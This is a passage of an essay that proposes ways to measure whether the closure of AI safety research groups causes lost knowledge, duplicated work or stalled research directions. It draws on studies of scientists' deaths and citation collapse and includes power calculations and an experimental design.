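Suppose the five interpretability researchers are about to disband. Before they leave, each writes down what the team found, including the sentence-length failure, and an organiser from outside the team stores the dated notes. The notes matter because people easily persuade themselves that they already knew a finding after reading it in somebody else's paper.

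Three years later, the organiser collects papers on lie detection from before and after the closure and removes the authors' names, acknowledgements and references. Two former members separately compare each paper with the notes and decide whether it repeats something the team had already found. The organiser does none of the judging, but finds out which authors had contact with the team by asking them and by checking their citations, acknowledgements and past employers. A repeated finding counts as duplicated work only if the authors didn't draw on the team's knowledge.

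The judges shouldn't know who had contact with the team, because knowing could affect their decisions. A former member who thinks the closure was a mistake might see duplication in any stranger's paper that loosely resembles her own. In a field this small she will recognise some of the papers anyway, so an outside expert should check a sample of them against the notes.

Even done well, this would miss most repeats of the sentence-length failure. A newcomer who wastes four months on the same method probably won't publish anything about it, for the same reason the original team didn't. So the organiser would also have to ask lie-detection researchers, perhaps once a year, what they had tried and abandoned. Logs from any AI agents they used could supply some of the answers.

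### Useful repetition and the baseline

Some repetition is useful. If a second team unknowingly repeats an experiment and gets the same result, the field has more reason to believe it. This may be stronger evidence than a deliberate replication, because the second team didn't know what result to expect. Retrying something that failed can also be useful. If the simpler lie detector failed on 2024 models, somebody should probably try it again on 2027 models.

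Researchers can also be right to work something out without first searching for earlier work, since searching takes time and may find nothing. A second team that discovers the sentence-length problem helps the field slightly, but by the fifth team, the four months of work are mostly wasted. A study should therefore record how much work each repeat took and whether it added anything.

People also duplicate the work of groups that are still open. Elisha Gray, for example, lost the race to patent the telephone to Alexander Graham Bell by two hours, and no group had closed. Topics whose groups survived can show how much duplication to expect without a closure.

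In an invented example, judges examine papers on the topics of several closed groups and on matched topics whose groups survived. On the closed groups' topics, the share of papers that duplicate earlier work rises from 12% before the closures to 30% afterwards. On the matched topics it rises from 10% to 18%. The closures' estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

(30 − 12) − (18 − 10) = 10 percentage points

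Looking only at the closed groups would have given 18 points, but eight of those presumably have a more general cause, such as rapid growth in the number of papers, which makes it harder to read them all.

The 10-point estimate depends on the assumption that duplication would have risen by eight points on both sets of topics if no group had closed. If it would instead have risen by the same proportion on both, the 12% would have become 21.6%, and the estimated effect would be 8.4 points.

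Former members may also move to the surviving groups and take their knowledge with them. This could reduce duplication on the matched topics and make the closures look more harmful than they were. The problem is serious in AI safety because the most natural comparison for a team at one AI company is a team at a rival, which is where several of Superalignment's researchers went.

The estimate is also imprecise. If each of the four percentages came from 100 papers, sampling error alone would mean the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +25 points. The judges would need more than 430 papers for each percentage, or over 1,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point effect. Few former members would read that many papers, and most AI safety topics don't have that many.

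### What happens to a field when its leader dies

The best evidence on stalled research again comes from researchers' deaths. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly and 5,267 of their co-authors. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal prominence, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover.

Co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the dead scientist's lost the most output, but those at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. The second finding is hard to interpret, since an institution may have helped the colleagues left behind. Azoulay and colleagues think the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. They found no sign that co-authors lost more output when the dead scientist had close ties to the people who awarded grants.

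The fall became statistically detectable only three or four years after the death. The paper suggests that the scientist's last ideas took time to run out, and that co-authors may not have felt the loss until they next applied for a grant. A study that followed a closed AI safety group for two years could therefore miss a large effect.

A 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues covered everyone who published in the dead scientists' subfields, not only co-authors. For each paper on which one of 452 scientists had been the senior author in the five years before death, they used the medical database PubMed to find other articles on the same subject. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

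Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these subfields after the death, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so other people's extra papers made up for the decline within five years.

Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers gain after a leading scientist dies, even though they can no longer learn from her, because outsiders are reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on her own subject. Deliberate obstruction doesn't seem to be the explanation, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 scientists had sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. The increase came almost entirely in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. It seemed to be smaller where her collaborators formed a close circle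 or held influential positions, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

Something similar may happen in AI safety. Kross thought outsiders kept strange ideas to themselves because they assumed MIRI had already tried them, and people might feel freer to suggest such ideas once the group closes. But after a closure, the famous researchers are still alive and may well be working on the same subject elsewhere, so newcomers have less reason to feel that the field is open.

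AI safety also has far fewer people who could move into a stalled research direction. It may have little more than a thousand full-time workers, while US medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. Even in biomedicine, the newcomers published more in the dead scientist's subfield but less elsewhere, so their total output didn't rise. If AI safety researchers did the same, one stalled direction would recover because people had left another.

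A study of stalled research directions should therefore separately count papers by former members, their collaborators and everyone else. It should also check whether the newcomers use the group's results, since most of the growth in biomedicine came from papers that didn't cite the dead scientist.

### Deciding when research has stalled

Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, provide a definition that could be a starting point. They studied 28,504 biomedical subfields, which they took from the 2019 study. For each year, they subtracted the citations a subfield had received two years earlier from those it received that year, then compared this change with the subfield's own history:

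z = (this change − the subfield's average change) ÷ the standard deviation of its changes

A subfield counted as collapsed if its *z* fell into the lowest 0.5% of all values in the study and then stayed negative on average. By 2019, 4,480 subfields (about 16%) had collapsed.

The formula adjusts for how volatile each subject normally is, so an ordinary bad year in a fashionable subject doesn't count as a collapse. But Kang and colleagues had citations going back to 1970, while most lines of AI safety research have only a few years of history, too little to show what a normal fluctuation looks like.

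The formula also measures attention rather than work. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, so people were still doing the research, but fewer others cited it. For a small AI safety group, checking whether anyone had made progress on each question the group left open would be simpler and more informative.

### When the idea was failing anyway

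A stalled research direction is hard to interpret mainly because bad research can cause both the stall and the closure. If a group spends five years on an idea that doesn't work, its funder may close the group, and other researchers may sensibly leave the idea alone. The closure would then appear to have stopped the research, even though no valuable work was lost.

Heart regeneration is an extreme example. Early this century, Piero Anversa and his collaborators reported that stem cells could repair damaged heart muscle, and other scientists cited the work heavily. According to Kang and colleagues, others then failed to reproduce the results, journals retracted more than 30 related papers, and Anversa had to leave Harvard. A leading researcher's departure and a collapse in citations can therefore look like a loss of vital expertise even when the research was unreliable. But the collapse also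 hurt researchers who had studied heart regeneration rigorously, so even a justified closure can stall good work in the same field.

Kang and colleagues found that collapses were more likely when a subfield's ideas had circulated mainly among closely connected scientists. They measured how far the people who cited a subfield were from its authors in the collaboration network. Subfields one standard deviation below the average distance had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above it. Subfields in which star scientists wrote a larger share of the papers also collapsed more often. The death of a leading scientist, which the model included as a control, made no detectable difference.

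Kang and colleagues argue that results from a close circle of researchers are less likely to hold up when strangers test them. If that's right, the groups whose closure seems most damaging, because nobody else does what they do, are also the ones whose work is most likely to be wrong. But AI safety is a small field in which most researchers are closely connected, so the same measurement would mark nearly all of its research as at risk, not just apparent examples such as MIRI's agent foundations work. Kang and colleagues also accept that small, dense networks may be crucial for starting risky projects.

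The reason for a closure can help show whether it caused research to stall. A stall in FHI's research is easier to attribute to the closure because the institute's dispute with Oxford was administrative. MIRI is the hardest case because it had doubts about agent foundations, so that work might have stalled anyway.

If work on a topic was already declining before the closure, the matched topic should also have been declining at the same rate. For FHI, this comparison would have to use years before the 2020 hiring freeze. But matching can't remove the problem entirely, because a group's members may know that an idea is in trouble well before their publications show it.

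A better check is possible because a closure usually ends a group's work on several lines of research at once. Outside experts could rate how promising each line was, reading only what the group had written before it closed. If the lines they rated highly stalled as often as the weak ones, failing ideas would be a poor explanation for the stalling. The closure may have done little harm if only the weak ones stalled.

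### Why a handful of closures can't settle it

Exit reduced citations to the disk-drive patents by an estimated 9%. Suppose closures have the same effect on AI safety papers, and somebody wants an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual standard of statistical significance. In the simplest model of citations, the Poisson model, they arrive independently at a steady average rate. The number of citations that the comparison papers would need is then:

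n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.91) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 1,850

The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the fall in citations. The 0.09 is the size of that fall, and the 1 + 0.91 allows for chance variation in both counts. The closed group's papers would receive 9% fewer citations, about 1,680, so the study needs roughly 1,800 citations for each group.

A few popular machine-learning papers can collect 1,800 citations in a couple of years, but those citations aren't independent. One survey article may cite ten of a group's papers at once, and a method added to a widely used software library may gain hundreds of citations for reasons unrelated to the closure. If the variance of the counts is five times what the Poisson model assumes, the study would need about 9,000 citations for each group rather than 1,800.

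The groups also differ from one another, and more citations wouldn't solve that problem. Suppose citations to a group's papers typically drift 20% up or down over a few years, whether or not the group closes. (This figure is invented, but it seems modest for a field that changes as quickly as AI.) A study would then need nearly 80 closed groups, each matched with a surviving one, to detect a 9% fall, however many citations each group had.

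AI safety has had about six prominent closures since 2024, and OpenAI denies one of them. If researchers matched each of the six closed groups with a surviving one and recorded only which did worse, all six comparisons would have to agree for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The probability of that happening by chance is about 3%. With only five closures it would be about 6%, so even a unanimous result would not be significant. Four of the six closures were at OpenAI, where the same managers, confidentiality rules and model releases could have affected all four.

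Even with data on 452 deaths and thousands of subfields, Azoulay and colleagues couldn't distinguish their estimated 5.2% increase in the total number of papers from no change. A very large effect would be easier to detect.

### A study someone could run

A more practical study would follow what a group knew and the questions it had left open. When a group announces that it is closing, an organiser would interview each member separately and ask what they were about to try, which questions they thought were worth pursuing, and what they had found but never written up. The organiser would do the same at a similar group that isn't closing. Each interview might produce a dozen questions and as many unwritten results.

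For the next three years, the organiser checks every six months whether a former member still uses each item, someone else has learnt it from her, another team is working it out again, or nobody is using it. An item would count as lost only in the last two cases, and only if no former member who still works in the field could use it. The same checks at the surviving group show how many items get forgotten even when nobody leaves.

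The study could measure delay using a method from *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), which examined the same change in patent law as Lück and colleagues. The paper recorded how long each patent took to receive its first, third, fifth and seventh citation from later patents, and found that the average delay fell by 12 to 20% after the change. For each open question, the organiser could record the time until the first and third new results. One new result may come from a former member finishing old work, so three are a better sign that research has resumed. If either result has not appeared when the study ends, the organiser should record a delay of at least three years, because leaving the question out would make the average delay look too short.

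The organiser can estimate the work needed to reconstruct a lost result by asking anyone who has worked it out again how many months and how much computing it took. If nobody has, the organiser can pay a capable newcomer to try, giving her the question but not the answer, as Kirgis and colleagues did with AI agents. A second newcomer could start with the original team's notes. If the first needs three months to discover that the simpler lie detector fails and the second needs a day to confirm it, the difference is a fair estimate of how much time the notes saved.

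The interviews would interfere with what they measure, because they would put unwritten results in writing. The organiser could make use of this by publishing a randomly chosen half of the results immediately and keeping the rest sealed for two years. Any result that might affect an urgent decision, such as whether to release a model, would have to be published immediately. If researchers repeated the sealed findings much more often than the published ones, the quality of the ideas couldn't explain the difference, because the split was random.

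Six groups with 30 unwritten results each would provide 90 findings to seal and 90 to publish. If other people repeated 30% of the sealed findings and 12% of the published ones, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. This experiment would measure the value of writing results down, not the effect of closing a group. But it would probably be more useful to the next group that has to close, and it wouldn't need 80 closures.

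Lists of findings can't capture tacit knowledge, so measuring it needs a different test. The researcher who can spot a faulty lie detector could sort a set of flagged sentences by whether they came from good or bad detectors. Newcomers would sort the same set. If she does much better, the organiser can test her new colleagues three years later to see whether any have learnt the skill from her.

Follow-up probably needs to last at least three years to be useful. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, co-authors' output took at least that long to fall detectably, so counts of papers and citations should continue for several more years, which would take very little work.

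It's too late to do this properly for groups that have already closed. FHI's former staff and MIRI's theorists could still compare recent papers with their old notebooks and emails, but they have spent more than two years reading other people's work and may no longer be sure what they knew in 2024. Former OpenAI staff would need the company's permission to describe most of what they remember. The next closure will be a better opportunity if a funder has found an organiser and agreed the rules beforehand, since members may start new jobs within weeks.
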